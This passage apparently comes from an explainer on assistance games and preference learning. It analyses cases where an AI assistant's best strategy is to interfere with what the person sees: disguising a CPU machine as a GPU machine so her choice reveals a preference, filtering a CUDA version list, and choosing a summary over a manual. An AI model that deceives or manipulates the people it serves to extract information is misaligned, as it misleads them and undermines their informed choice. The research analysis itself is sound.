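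Suppose both machines in the first choice are CPU machines, one from each brand. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. But the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters later, although she gets her favourite brand only half the time. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the average rewards are:

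| What happens | First choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real machines and tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise hides the brands but creates a comparison that the real machines don't offer, much as the flat-hunter's mistake about a noisy flat did. The assistant has to account for what the person believed she was choosing between. If it ignored the disguise, it would draw conclusions about AMD and Intel from a choice that had nothing to do with either brand.

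The disguise can work even if she knows the assistant sometimes uses it. Some offers of a GPU machine are real, so picking the type she prefers is still her best choice.

She could avoid the need for a disguise by using her choice as a code, picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This also gives an average of 10.5, but she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which machine she wants now. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They call a person naive if she picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward when her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world. In this example, every best pair of strategies involves either a person who isn't naive or an assistant that interferes.

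### When communication removes the incentive

Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't solve the problem if she can't reply, because only she has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both can send messages freely, there is always a best pair of strategies in which she acts naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. In the example, she says which type of machine she prefers and also gets her favourite CPU, for a total of 11.

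The theorem assumes that sending messages doesn't lower the total and that each side understands the other. Real communication takes time, and if her answering lowered the total by more than 0.5, the disguise would give a better result. Asking once is easy, but asking before each of many decisions would be a burden.

An assistant may also interfere to tell the person something. Suppose she wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software. If it can't send her messages, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list she sees, so that any version she picks will work. If it could message her, it wouldn't need to interfere. When she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more about compatibility from the shortened list than she would from the full one. With the disguised machines, she can't tell which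 brand she is getting even if she knows the assistant's rule.

### Easier choices can reveal less

An assistant can also have a reason to interfere when neither side has anything to tell the other. In a third example, the person must choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual shows which option is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so after reading it she expects the better option to be worth 4. If she chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time when she knows the difference is 1, 99.9% when she knows it is 7, and 98% after reading the summary. Her average reward is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant shows her the summary.

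This result depends on the Boltzmann model and the value of β. A person who chooses almost at random does better with the manual.

In this example, the assistant already knows what the options are worth to her. If it had to learn their values from her choices, the manual would be more useful, because her choices after reading it would reveal the differences of 1 and 7 separately, while the summary would let it learn only their average, 4. Laidlaw and Russell describe a similar trade-off in choosing which questions to ask people. Some methods favour easy questions because people answer them more reliably, but a learner can't determine the doctor's threshold precisely without seeing her decisions about the patients she finds hardest.
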